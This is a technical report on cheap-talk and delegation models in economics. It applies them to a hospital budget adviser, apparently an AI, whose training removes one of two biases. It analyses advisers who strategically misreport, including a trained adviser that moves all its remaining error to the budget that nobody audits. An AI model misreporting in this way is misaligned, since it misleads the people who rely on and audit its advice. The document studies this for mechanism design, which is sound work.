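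Salespeople often prefer a customer who is enthusiastic about one product to one who is lukewarm about two, because the enthusiastic customer is more likely to buy. Suppose the customer will buy at most one product, and only the customer knows the value of walking away, which is uniform on [0,1]. The chance of a sale then equals the higher of the two ratings. It is 1/2 without advice and 2/3 if the salesperson truthfully says which product is better. This advice also raises the customer's average payoff from 0.63 to 0.72.

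Such advice never hurts a single decision-maker, but it can hurt a group. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a defence lawyer addressing two jurors, one concerned with whether the defendant is guilty and the other with whether the defendant deserves punishment. Conviction requires both votes. In the uniform case, each juror votes to convict with a probability equal to the estimated strength of the case on the aspect that juror cares about. If the lawyer says nothing, the chance of conviction is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. If the lawyer says which aspect of the case is weaker, the chance falls to 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Each juror then has better information, but the change in the other's vote leaves both worse off on average. A prosecutor with the same knowledge would do better to stay silent.

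### Ranking many issues

Most advisers care at least a little about the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) had earlier studied rankings by such advisers in *Comparative cheap talk*. Suppose the hospital has N budgets, nothing distinguishes them in advance, and the agent weights them equally and has the same bias b on each. The agent ranks the budgets by need, and the director spends more on those ranked higher.

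Consider whether the agent would gain by swapping two budgets in the ranking. Let θ and θ′ be the right amounts, with θ the larger, and let h and l be the high and low amounts that the director sets for the two ranks. Under the quadratic loss, swapping them increases the agent's loss by

2(h − l)(θ − θ′).

The bias doesn't affect which ranking the agent prefers, because the director spends a total of h + l on the two budgets whichever ranking the agent reports. The agent therefore strictly prefers to rank them correctly, even if its bias is so large that it could convey nothing about any single budget. The general condition for a credible ranking is that both parties want to spend more on an issue when the corresponding fact is higher. Coarser rankings, such as a list of the top three, are also credible under this condition.

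Rankings become more informative as the number of issues grows. When N facts are independent and uniform, the one ranked kth from the bottom has an expected value of k/(N + 1), and the remaining error per budget averages 1/(6(N + 1)). This error is 0.056 with two budgets and 0.028 with five, which is below the 0.031 from talking about each budget separately at b = 0.1. With 19 budgets it is 0.0083, below the 0.0087 from the best separate caps. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that for independent, identically distributed facts, a complete ranking comes arbitrarily close to full information as the number of issues grows. Giving the agent full discretion doesn't improve with more decisions, because each one still misses by b. But if the right amounts share a common component, such as the severity of the winter, the ranking contains no information about it.

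The adviser may prefer to say less than the principal would like. In one of their examples, a professor wants as many of three students as possible to get jobs, and an employer will hire anyone with an expected ability above 0.6. A complete ranking gives expected abilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so only the top student gets a job. If the professor names the top two without saying which is better, each has an expected ability of 0.625, and both get jobs.

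### Why rankings need symmetry

The bias cancels only if it is the same on both budgets and the agent gives them equal weight. Small differences do little harm because the ranking can include a handicap to offset them. For two uniform budgets with equal weights, Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that a fixed handicap is enough as long as the two biases differ by less than 1/2.

Larger differences between the biases require a comparison that also weights the two facts unequally. Suppose the bias is 1 on medicines and 1/4 on prevention. The agent could reveal nothing by talking about either budget alone. In equilibrium, though, it can say whether θ2 exceeds 0.16 + 0.11θ1. If θ2 does, the director sets medicines at 0.49 and prevention at 0.61. Otherwise, the director sets medicines at 0.54 and prevention at 0.11. Because the agent's bias on medicines is so large, a small cut there offsets a large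 increase in prevention. The comparison roughly halves the error on prevention, from 0.083 to 0.042, but reveals almost nothing about medicines.

When the biases are larger, informative talk requires the agent's weights to be closer to equal. If the bias b on both budgets is 1/2, an informative equilibrium exists as long as neither weight is more than three times the other. If b is 1, the limit falls to 5/3. Both figures match the formula (4b + 1)/(4b − 1), the ratio at which one of the two messages shrinks to a single corner of the square. At b = 5, the formula gives 1.11. This agrees with Levy and Razin's result that weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, rule out informative talk when the biases are large.

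Having more issues can make up for a lack of symmetry between them, because some will probably be similar. Suppose the issues are independent and the agent's bias is 1 on each, but the weights it puts on them vary by up to a factor of ten. With six issues, at least two must have weights within a factor of 5/3 of each other, and the agent can credibly compare those two.

Symmetry matters for an adviser with a large bias but not for one with state-independent preferences, even though the second is the limit of the first. A state-independent adviser likes two messages equally in every state or in none, so equilibrium imposes only one condition, which can be met by rotating the line between the messages. When preferences depend on the facts, the adviser must be indifferent at every point on that boundary, and there may be no line that achieves this.

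If the bias is large, though, the remaining temptation to lie is small in proportion to what the adviser has at stake. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal biases, the rotating-line argument has the adviser report whether θ2 is above or below 0.10 + 0.79θ1. This is not an exact equilibrium at any finite bias, but the two messages differ in value to the adviser only through the small part of the loss that depends on the facts, and this part stays the same size as the bias grows. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that if the adviser's loss is the plain distance from its ideal, any fixed cost of lying, however small, ensures honesty once the bias is large enough. With squared distances, the cost of lying must grow in proportion to the bias. Levy and Razin reach the opposite verdict on the same kind of adviser mainly because they require honesty to be exactly optimal, while Chakraborty and Harbaugh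 allow a slight reluctance to lie.

### What a state-independent adviser can secure

The decisions considered so far can take any value on a scale. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) dropped this restriction and studied how well an adviser can do in equilibrium when its preferences don't depend on the facts. An adviser can *secure* a payoff if some way of releasing information gives it at least that payoff whichever message results, even if it has no incentive to follow that plan. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that a payoff above what the adviser would get by staying silent is possible in equilibrium exactly when the adviser can secure it.

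In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Only one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, so silence gives the think tank 0. Complete honesty would give it 1 or 2 depending on which reform is good, so it can secure 1. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

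The remedy is to make the tempting message less informative. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right with probability 3/4. This leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and the lawmaker passes the reform half the time. Each recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it has no reason to depart from this rule. The customer's muted response to praise for the favoured product works similarly.

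Lipnowski and Ravid (2017), in an earlier version of *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, compare this with what the think tank could get by committing in advance to the same pattern of recommendations. The lawmaker could then pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommended it, which would raise the think tank's average payoff from 1 to 5/3. The lawmaker would be no worse off, so ordinary talk forgoes a gain that the two could share. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that cheap talk with a state-independent adviser is inefficient in this way unless the adviser's favourite action is certain to happen.

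Lipnowski and Ravid consider a salesperson who wants a sale but does not mind which product the customer buys. They found that if the products' qualities are independent and identically distributed, no cheap talk serves the salesperson better than naming the best product. With N products whose qualities are uniformly distributed, the chance of a sale is then N/(N + 1).

### Biased recommendations in an experiment

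*Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019) tested several of these predictions on 80 students at Indiana University. In each of four sessions, ten students played experts and ten played clients. The expert knew which of two projects, A or B, was good and recommended one. The client could choose A, B or an outside option worth between $0 and $10, whose value only the client knew. The expert earned nothing if the client took the outside option.

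Each session had four treatments of ten rounds. In the first, the expert earned $8 from either project and the good one was worth $10 to the client. In the second, the expert earned $10 from A and $5 from B. In the third, the expert was equally likely to have either of these two pay schemes, and the client did not know which. In the fourth, the expert again earned $8 from either project, but B was worth only $5 to the client when it was good. The table covers the last five rounds of each treatment.

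| Treatment | Expert recommended A when B was good | Expert recommended B when A was good | Client accepted A when recommended | Client accepted B when recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher pay for A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden pay, expert paid more for A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Hidden pay, expert paid equally | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| A worth more to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

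When experts were paid equally for A and B, clients accepted 79% of recommendations. Without advice, a client maximising expected earnings would have chosen A or B only half the time, so recommendations helped the experts, as the theory predicts. When experts were paid more for A, they pushed A, and clients distrusted advice to choose it. When clients could not see how the expert was paid, even evenly paid experts often falsely recommended B, because recommending A looked suspicious. In the last treatment, experts pandered to clients by recommending the project clients already favoured.

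Experts lied less than pure cheap talk would predict. When A paid twice as much as B, an expert with no aversion to lying should have recommended A every time, which would have told clients nothing. Experts recommended A only 41% of the time when B was good. Chung and Harbaugh attribute this to a dislike of lying that varies from person to person. When the theory predicted lying, seven of the 40 experts lied at least 80% of the time and eight lied less than 20% of the time. In their model, even a very small dislike of lying rules out babbling and leaves a single equilibrium, which partly answers the worry about indifferent advisers.

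Clients did not make full use of this honesty. In the treatment with higher pay for A, a recommendation of A was right about 68% of the time, so a client who maximised expected earnings would have accepted it in 68% of cases. Clients accepted it in only 45%. They still earned about $27 on average over the four treatments, compared with $20 if they had always taken the outside option and $37.50 if the experts had never lied and the clients had responded optimally.

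The predicted differences in experts' lying appeared in all four sessions. But Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as a single observation, so the lowest possible p-value in their main test is 1/16. All the students also went through the treatments in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effects of incentives from those of experience.

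## What happens to advice when training removes one of two biases?

Suppose the hospital's adviser starts with the same bias on both budgets, (b, b), and training against the pharmacy's records changes this to (0, b). The bias vector's length falls from b√2 to b, and its direction turns from the diagonal to the prevention axis. The length determines how much the adviser can reveal in total, and the direction determines which budget the missing information concerns. The papers do not study training, so the before-and-after comparisons below are this report's own calculations using the published models.

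### When the remaining bias is large

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, proved a condition that any two decisions in an equilibrium must meet, whatever the distribution of the facts. If d is the difference between the two decisions, then

2|b·d| ≤ |d|².

Decisions can be arbitrarily close together in the direction perpendicular to the bias vector, so exact reports are possible in that direction, but decisions that differ along the bias vector must be at least twice its length apart. Before training, this minimum distance is 2√2 × b along the diagonal of the square of possible budgets, which is √2 long. After training, it is 2b across the square, which is 1 wide. In both cases, once b reaches 1/2, the adviser cannot separate two decisions that differ only along its bias vector.

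We assume b is at least 1/2. Before training, the adviser reports the difference between the two facts exactly, and the director divides a total of 1 to match. Both budgets are off by (1 − θ1 − θ2)/2, which has variance 1/24, so the error is 1/24 on each budget and 1/12 in total.

After training, the adviser reports θ1 exactly and nothing about θ2, so the director leaves prevention at 1/2. The error is zero on medicines and 1/12 on prevention.

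The total error is 1/12 both before and after training, but training moves all of it to the prevention budget, which nobody can check. The auditor sees the medicines error fall from 1/24 to zero but cannot see the prevention error double to 1/12.

Which adviser's report leads to better budgets depends on the year. If the right budgets are 0.9 for medicines and 0.1 for prevention, the untrained adviser's report leads to exactly those amounts, while the trained adviser's report leads to 0.9 and 0.5. If the right budgets are 0.9 and 0.7, the untrained adviser reports a difference of 0.2 and the director sets 0.6 and 0.4, so both budgets are 0.3 too low. The trained adviser's report again leads to 0.9 and 0.5, so only prevention is too low, by 0.2.

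The averages agree because in both cases the adviser reveals everything except the component of the state along its bias vector. The two facts are independent and have the same variance, so this component has variance 1/12 whichever way the vector points. If u is the bias vector scaled to length 1, the error on decision i is uᵢ²/12, and the errors on the two decisions always add up to 1/12.

### What a shorter bias vector adds

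When b is below 1/4, the trained adviser can also report an interval for prevention, as in the one-budget case. The untrained adviser can report either an interval for each budget separately or the exact difference. The table uses whichever of the two gives the lower error.

| Bias b | Error on each budget before | Total error before | Error on prevention after (also the total) |
|---|---|---|---|
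| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Up to a bias of about 0.14, training eliminates the medicines error, leaves the prevention error unchanged, and halves the total. Above 0.14, the untrained adviser does better by reporting the difference. Training makes that report unavailable, so it raises the prevention error, but it still lowers the total error until the bias reaches 1/4.

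If θ1 and θ2 are independent and normal with variance 1, the component of the state along the bias vector is independent of the component at right angles to it. Kazıklı and colleagues point out that the problem then splits in two. The adviser reports the component at right angles exactly, and the component along the vector is an ordinary one-dimensional problem whose bias is the vector's length. The total error therefore depends only on the length of the vector, and how that error is divided between the budgets depends only on its direction.

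If the bias on each budget starts at half a standard deviation, training shortens the bias vector from 0.71 to 0.50, which reduces the total error from 0.80 to 0.64. But the error on prevention rises from 0.40 to 0.64, because the vector has turned to lie along the prevention axis and all the remaining error is now on that budget.

### Training that stops halfway

In practice, training may reduce the medicines bias without removing it. For two independent facts with the same distribution, Kazıklı and colleagues proved that an adviser with unequal, nonzero biases can report a linear combination of the facts exactly only if they are normally distributed. When the facts are uniform, such an adviser must use coarser messages. Kazıklı and colleagues cite Sémirat's proof that an informative equilibrium with two messages exists on the uniform square for every bias vector.

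Suppose the biases start at (1, 1) and training halves the first, giving (0.5, 1). In one equilibrium, the adviser says whether θ1 exceeds 0.44 + 0.60θ2. If it does, the director sets medicines at 0.81 and prevention at 0.31. Otherwise, the director sets medicines at 0.39 and prevention at 0.57. The error is 0.048 on medicines and 0.071 on prevention, both higher than the 0.042 when the untrained adviser reported the difference between θ1 and θ2.

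Equilibria with more messages may reduce the error, but only by a limited amount. When both biases are very large and one is half the other, Levy and Razin's limit on the number of decisions is three on the uniform square. The boundaries between the three messages then have only one possible pair of positions, and the total error is 7/72, or 0.097, compared with 0.083 under either no training or complete training. An adviser partway through training can therefore be worse than an untrained or fully trained one, at least when the facts are uniformly distributed and the biases are large. This does not happen with normally distributed facts, because the total error then depends only on the length of the bias vector, which shrinks throughout training.

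### Many decisions

Suppose there are N decisions, each with its own independent standard normal fact, and the adviser has the same large bias b on k of them. Kazıklı and colleagues proved that, for independent normal facts with equal variances, the adviser can reveal everything except the component along the bias vector. It therefore reports the facts behind the unbiased decisions exactly. For the biased decisions, it reports how each fact differs from the average of the k facts, but very little about that average.

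The missing component has variance 1 regardless of the number of biased decisions, k, so about one unit of error remains, with 1/k on each biased decision. As training removes the biases one at a time, this error becomes concentrated on fewer decisions. The total stays close to 1 until training removes the last bias, and then falls to zero.

The error is slightly less than 1 because an adviser can always convey some information about a normally distributed fact. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) proves that for such a fact an equilibrium exists with any number of intervals, however large the bias, and that more intervals mean a lower error. With a large bias, however, nearly all of the intervals cover very rare events. A proof in *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) implies that, for an adviser who wants to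 overspend, the number of intervals wholly above the mean is at most the standard deviation divided by twice the bias. If the bias is more than half a standard deviation, there are none. An adviser with a bias of one standard deviation can report whether the fact is more than about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. It reports such a value about 1% of the time, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.93.

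The table shows ten decisions, with a bias of one standard deviation on each decision that training has not yet reached.

| Biased decisions left | Error on each of them | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0 | none left | 0 |

Fixing nine of the ten biases thus removes about 7% of the error, and fixing the tenth removes the rest. Without training, each decision's share of the error shrinks as N grows. Kazıklı and colleagues make a related point in communication engineering terms. With many normally distributed facts and the same bias on each, the one dimension of conflict becomes negligible, and on average the receiver does as well as if the sender had no bias. In this sense, an adviser that exaggerates everything equally is easier to use than one that exaggerates a single thing.

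### Old questions to a trained adviser

An untrained adviser wants b added to both figures, which does not change which is larger, so the rankings that Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) studied are believable from it. After training, the adviser wants b added only to the prevention figure, and that can change which is larger.

Suppose the director still treats the ranking as honest, giving 2/3 to the budget the adviser names and 1/3 to the other. The trained adviser names prevention whenever θ2 + b exceeds θ1. At b = 0.5, this happens in seven out of eight cases, and the total error is 1/6, up from 1/9 when the ranking was honest. The director would get the same error by ignoring the adviser. At b = 1, the adviser always names prevention and the error is 2/9, which is worse than if the director ignored the adviser.

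The same problem arises if the director keeps asking for the exact difference. With b = 0.2, the trained adviser understates θ1 − θ2 by 0.2, except in rare cases near the end of the scale. Medicines then gets 0.1 less than it would after an honest report, and prevention gets 0.1 more. The total error rises from 0.083 to about 0.103, and the medicines budget is too low on average, although the adviser has no bias on medicines.

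A director who knows about the training can correct for it with a handicap, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh recommend when the issues are not symmetric, but the handicap has to be large. With the handicap at b = 0.3, the adviser names medicines only if θ1 exceeds θ2 by at least 0.67, which happens about 6% of the time, and the total error is 0.149. Asking for the medicines figure instead gives a total error of 0.083, so the director should change the question when training changes the bias.

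### Two advisers trained on the same records

Training can also undo the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose adviser A has a bias of (0.3, 0.1) and adviser B a bias of (0.1, 0.3). These vectors are not parallel, so Battaglini's theorem applies and the director can learn both facts. If the hospital trains both advisers against the pharmacy's records, the biases become (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.3), which are parallel. Either adviser can report the medicines figure, but neither agrees with the director along any direction that involves prevention.

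After training, the director faces a single decision, on prevention, with two biased advisers. Both want to overspend, so the director can believe the lower of their two reports, an arrangement that Battaglini found weak. If training instead left them biased in opposite directions, Battaglini's 1999 version shows that full revelation would be possible in principle only if the sizes of the two biases added up to at most 0.5, half the range of the facts. When both biases are large, no fully revealing equilibrium survives a small chance of mistakes. It is more dependable to ask only adviser A, whose bias of 0.1 gives a prevention error of 0.031.

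In theory, the slightest imperfection in the training would restore full revelation, because the theorem holds however close to parallel the biases are. Suppose A ends with a bias of (0.01, 0.3) and B with (0, 0.3). A would report θ2 and B would report θ1 + 30θ2. A would be honest because, with B's report fixed, overstating prevention by 0.01 would reduce the medicines budget by 0.3. But a hospital could hardly rely on this, because an honest mistake of 0.01 by A would also shift the medicines budget by 0.3, and many pairs of reports would imply a medicines budget outside the possible range.

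Keeping an untrained copy of the adviser is more promising. Its bias is (b, b) and the trained copy's is (0, b), so the two biases are far from parallel. The director asks the trained copy for the total and the untrained copy for the prevention figure. The trained copy can then affect only medicines, on which it has no bias, because the other report fixes the prevention figure. The untrained copy can only move money between the two budgets, since the total is fixed, and its equal biases cancel. Both copies report honestly and the error is zero for any b, provided both know the facts exactly, report privately and do not coordinate. On the unit square, some pairs of reports can still contradict each other, so the director also needs a way of responding to contradictions that discourages lying. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, receivers did best when each sender could speak on only one dimension,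 which suggests that the director should ask each copy one question and accept no other messages.

### Which assumptions matter

The unchanged total depends more on the untrained adviser's circumstances than on the trained adviser's. If the facts are independent, the trained adviser can report θ1 exactly whatever their distributions. Before training, an exact report of the difference between two identically distributed facts requires the distribution to be symmetric around its mean, as Kazıklı and colleagues proved. (If the adviser wanted too much of one budget and equally too little of the other, it could report the total exactly without any symmetry.)

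For normal facts with variances σ1² and σ2² and covariance c, Kazıklı and colleagues give a condition under which an exact report is possible:

b1b2(σ2² − σ1²) + (b1² − b2²)c = 0.

When the biases are equal, the second term disappears, so the variances must be equal but the facts may be correlated. If training then removes the first bias (b1 = 0), the first term disappears instead, and the facts must be uncorrelated, though their variances may now differ.

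Suppose the facts are independent but their variances are 1 for medicines and 2 for prevention. An untrained adviser with large, equal biases conveys almost nothing, because any report about the difference also changes the total budget, so the total error is close to 3. Training reduces the error to 2 by removing all of the medicines error without adding to the prevention error. Correlation between the facts makes training less helpful, because it gives the trained adviser a reason to distort the medicines figure too. In the extreme case, a single fact determines both budgets, and the comparison has to be redone from scratch.

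Unequal weights in the adviser's loss, like unequal variances, can silence an untrained adviser with large biases but not a trained one. The director's own weights don't affect what either adviser can communicate, but they do affect which adviser the director should prefer. If the director weights a miss on prevention twice as heavily as the same miss on medicines, the weighted error with a large bias rises from 0.125 to 0.167 when training removes the medicines bias. If the director weights medicines twice as heavily, the error falls from 0.125 to 0.083. The first case deserves attention because a decision that is hard to measure may well also be important.

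The calculations also assume a strategic adviser, who anticipates the director's response when reporting. A language model might instead always state θ1 + b1 and θ2 + b2. A director who knew the biases could subtract them and make no error before or after training. A director who took the figures at face value would have an error of 2b² before training and b² after it, with the error on prevention unchanged. In neither case would removing one bias harm the other decision.

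Commitment by the adviser would have the same effect as a known habit. Sarıtaş and colleagues show that an adviser who could commit to a reporting rule before seeing the facts would choose to reveal everything, because its expected loss exceeds the director's by |b|² under every rule. An AI developer might be able to make such a commitment for the system, for instance by fixing and publishing how it reports, but the director would have to be able to check that the system follows the rule on prevention too.

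The director has to know the adviser's bias vector to ask the right question. The director should ask about the difference if the bias is (b, b) and about the medicines figure if it is (0, b). A director who is unsure whether the training worked cannot tell which to ask about.

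## What changes when both decisions depend on the same fact?

Suppose a single number, such as how many patients the hospital will treat next year, determines both budgets. The right amounts for medicines and prevention are then the same figure, θ, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. With no information, the error is still 1/12 on each budget, or 1/6 in total.

Consider first an adviser who only gives advice. Whatever it says, the director forms one estimate of θ and sets both budgets at that amount, y. The adviser's loss is therefore

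(y − θ − b1)² + (y − θ − b2)² = 2(y − θ − m)² + (b1 − b2)²/2,

where m = (b1 + b2)/2 is the average of the two biases. Nothing the adviser says can change the last term, so it behaves like an adviser with a bias of m on a single decision. The earlier formulas for intervals and errors apply, with m in place of b. Koessler and Martimort derived this result for uniform facts in their 2008 working paper. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, proved it for other distributions and other losses, provided the adviser's loss has the same form on both decisions. If the losses are quadratic but the adviser gives them unequal weights, the weighted average of the biases takes the place of m.

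With biases of (0.3, 0.3), the average is 0.3 and the adviser conveys nothing. Training changes the biases to (0, 0.3), which average 0.15. The adviser can now say whether θ is above or below 0.2, and the director sets both budgets at 0.6 if it is above and 0.1 if it is below. The error on each budget falls from 0.083 to 0.043, so removing the bias on medicines reduces the error on prevention by the same amount as the error on medicines.

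With separate facts, the same training made the prevention error worse because the adviser could no longer credibly report the difference between the facts. When both decisions depend on the same fact, that difference is always zero, so training causes no such loss of information.

Opposite biases give the reverse result. An adviser with biases of (0.3, −0.3) wants to overspend on medicines and underspend on prevention. If the director believes the adviser's report and the adviser exaggerates θ by e, the adviser's loss is (e − 0.3)² + (e + 0.3)², or 0.18 + 2e², which is smallest when e is zero. The adviser therefore reports θ exactly, and both budgets are right. If training then removes the medicines bias, the average bias becomes −0.15 and the error on each budget rises from zero to 0.043, including the medicines budget that the training was meant to improve.

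More generally, setting the medicines bias b1 to zero makes talk more informative only if it brings the average of the two biases closer to zero. This always happens when the biases have the same sign, but when they have opposite signs, it happens only if b1 was more than twice the size of the other bias. Partial cancellation can still be useful. With biases of (0.3, −0.28), the average is 0.01, and the adviser can distinguish seven intervals with an error of 0.003 on each budget.

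The trained adviser has no bias on medicines, but the medicines error is still 0.043 because the director could also use an exact medicines figure to work out the right amount for prevention. An auditor would be wrong to take the remaining error as a sign of leftover bias on medicines.

A director who knows that one number determines both budgets can do better by scoring the prevention figures against the pharmacy's records too and training away both biases. The comparison matters when developers have scored only the medicines figures, perhaps because they trained one adviser for many hospitals and the two budgets depend on the same number in only a few of them.

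### One speaker and two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a closely related problem, in which one informed speaker addresses two listeners who each make their own decision. There are two possible states, and each listener has two actions. In state 1, the speaker gains v1 from the first listener and w1 from the second if they believe the truth rather than a lie. The corresponding gains in state 2 are v2 and w2. In private, the speaker is honest with the first listener only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. When the speaker addresses both listeners publicly, the same condition applies to the sums v1 + w1 and v2 + w2.

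A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private is also honest in public, but one who is honest in public may not be honest in private. For example, a firm wants a high credit rating from its bond-raters and modest wage demands from its union. In private, it would tell the raters that business is good and the union that business is bad, so neither has reason to believe it. A public statement can be credible because the two temptations offset each other. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, and an adviser with biases of (0.3, −0.3) is an example.

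If the speaker would be honest with only one of the two listeners in private, a public statement may be credible to both (*one-sided discipline*) or to neither (*subversion*), depending on which relationship matters more. Partial debiasing produces an adviser of this kind, who is unbiased on medicines but biased on prevention. The director still learns something about θ when the biases are (0, 0.3). When they are (0, 0.5), the average bias is 1/4, so the director learns nothing, even for the decision about medicines.

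The hospital could try to avoid subversion by giving the two budgets to separate offices and having the adviser speak to each in private. The adviser would tell the medicines office the exact figure, and would tell the prevention office nothing if its bias there is 1/4 or more. In that case, the total error would be 0.083. At a bias of 0.3, this is slightly better than the 0.087 from a single message to one director, but for biases between 1/4 and about 0.29, the single message is better. Goltsman and Pavlov found that below 1/4, the advantage switches back and forth as the bias shrinks. Separate offices also require the medicines office to keep the figure secret from the prevention office, even though the prevention office needs it too.

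Goltsman and Pavlov showed that combining public and private messages can produce less error than using either alone. With biases of (0, 0.25), the adviser first announces to both offices whether θ is above or below 0.27. If it is below, the adviser privately tells the medicines office the exact value. If it is above, the adviser says nothing more to either office. The total error is 0.067, compared with 0.073 for a public message alone and 0.083 for private messages alone. The public announcement helps because it prevents the adviser from telling the medicines office that θ is low while telling the prevention office that it is high.

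### Discipline in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students in four sessions. A computer tossed a coin, and only the sender saw the result. The sender reported heads or tails, truthfully or not, and each receiver chose one of two actions. Students first played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, with new partners and roles each round. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, and both receivers saw the same message.

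In the mutual discipline game, the receivers wanted to match their actions to the coin. The sender wanted one action from the first receiver and the other from the second, whatever the coin showed. When both receivers heard the message, the sender earned 30 points if they believed a truth and 20 points if they believed a lie.

In the table, a receiver "followed" a message by taking the action that would be best if the message were true. For the first three games, theory predicts that senders are always truthful in public and receivers always trust them. For the last two, it predicts that public messages carry no information, so senders should be truthful half the time and receivers should follow half the messages.

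| Three-person game | Truthful to first receiver alone | Truthful to second receiver alone | Truthful to both together | First receiver followed public message | Second receiver followed public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
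| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Mutual discipline worked almost as well as the theory predicts. Senders who were truthful about half the time with a single receiver were truthful 94% of the time with two, and receivers believed them. Adding a second receiver changed senders' honesty as predicted in all ten comparisons, and receivers' trust in eight of them.

Under one-sided discipline, the sender had more to gain from the aligned receiver's trust than from deceiving the other receiver, and told the truth 92% of the time. The receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's still acted against the message in 83% of cases. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver's influence on the sender. Receivers made fewer such mistakes as the session went on, and improved fastest in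 the games they found hardest.

A director who sets both budgets is less likely to overlook one of them, but still has to work out how the adviser's interests combine. Every session of the experiment began with the two-person games, so some of the apparent effect of a second receiver may be due to practice. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) found in a separate experiment that public communication disciplined senders, though much less than the theory predicts.

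### Using the gap between two decisions as a price

A director who delegates can commit to a menu of budget pairs and let the agent choose one. Koessler and Martimort found the best menu when both decisions depend on one uniformly distributed fact, in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (2012). In their model, the agent has the same ideal for both decisions and the principal has different ones, but relabelling the decisions turns their model into the hospital's problem.

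They begin with the incentive condition. If the menu leads to budgets y1 and y2 in state θ, the agent must not gain by choosing the pair meant for a slightly different state. This requires

y1′(y1 − θ − b1) + y2′(y2 − θ − b2) = 0,

where y1′ and y2′ are the rates at which the budgets rise with θ. The total of the two budgets must also never fall as θ rises.

With one decision there is only one term, so either the budget doesn't respond to θ, as at a cap, or the agent gets exactly what it wants. With two decisions, the terms can cancel. If an agent with biases of (0, 0.3) must set both budgets at θ + 0.15, medicines gets 0.15 more than the agent wants and prevention gets 0.15 less. A slightly higher choice would bring prevention closer to the agent's ideal and move medicines further from it, and these effects offset each other.

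The next step is to describe the budgets by their sum, s = y1 + y2, and their spread, d = y2 − y1. The agent would like a spread of D = b2 − b1, and the director would like none. In these terms,

agent's loss = (s − 2θ − 2m)²/2 + (d − D)²/2,

director's loss = (s − 2θ)²/2 + d²/2.

The state affects the agent's loss only through the total of the two decisions. A given spread adds the same amount to that loss in every state, so the director can use the spread to separate agents that have seen different states. The director can pair large totals with a spread that the agent dislikes, and small totals with one close to what it wants. An agent that has seen a high θ cares more about getting a large total and will accept the worse spread, while an agent that has seen a low θ will not. Koessler and Martimort call the spread a costly screening device, because the director also loses whenever the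 spread differs from zero.

To find the best menu, let W(θ) be the agent's loss when it makes its favourite choice in state θ. A small change in θ has only its direct effect on W, because the agent's choice was already the best available. Therefore

W′ = −2(s − 2θ − 2m).

Once W is known, this equation gives the sum in every state, and the formula for the agent's loss gives the spread, since (d − D)² = 2W − (W′)²/4. The director now has to choose a single function, W, that minimises the expected error. This is difficult because the spread does not enter the director's loss as simply as a money payment would. Koessler and Martimort solved the problem with the calculus of variations, which finds the best function the way ordinary calculus finds the best number.

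When the biases differ, the best menu leads the agent to pick a different pair of budgets for every value of θ, and never gives it the pair it would like best. The menu has no cap because, wherever a cap would hold both budgets constant, the director can do slightly better by letting the total rise a little and requiring a spread the agent likes less in return. Delegation is therefore always better than a fixed pair of budgets, even when the biases are so large that, on one decision alone, the director would do best to give the agent no choice.

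The best menu has no simple formula, but it can be computed numerically. For biases of (0, 0.3), it runs from budgets of 0 for medicines and 0.21 for prevention, through 0.50 for each, to 1.00 for medicines and 0.79 for prevention. The agent wants prevention to get 0.3 more than medicines. Prevention gets 0.21 more at the lowest total budget and 0.21 less at the highest. The total error is about 0.029, with 0.013 on medicines and 0.016 on prevention.

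### A simpler rule

Koessler and Martimort also examined a rule that a director could write down in one line. In the hospital's terms, the two budgets must be equal, and neither may exceed 1 − m. With equal budgets, the agent's loss has the same form as under cheap talk, so it sets both at θ + m until it reaches the cap. The total error is twice the one-decision figure for a bias of m:

total error = 2m² − 8m³/3.

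If the two biases are equal, this is the best possible rule. The agent and the director then want the same spread, and separate caps on the two budgets would lead to the same decisions.

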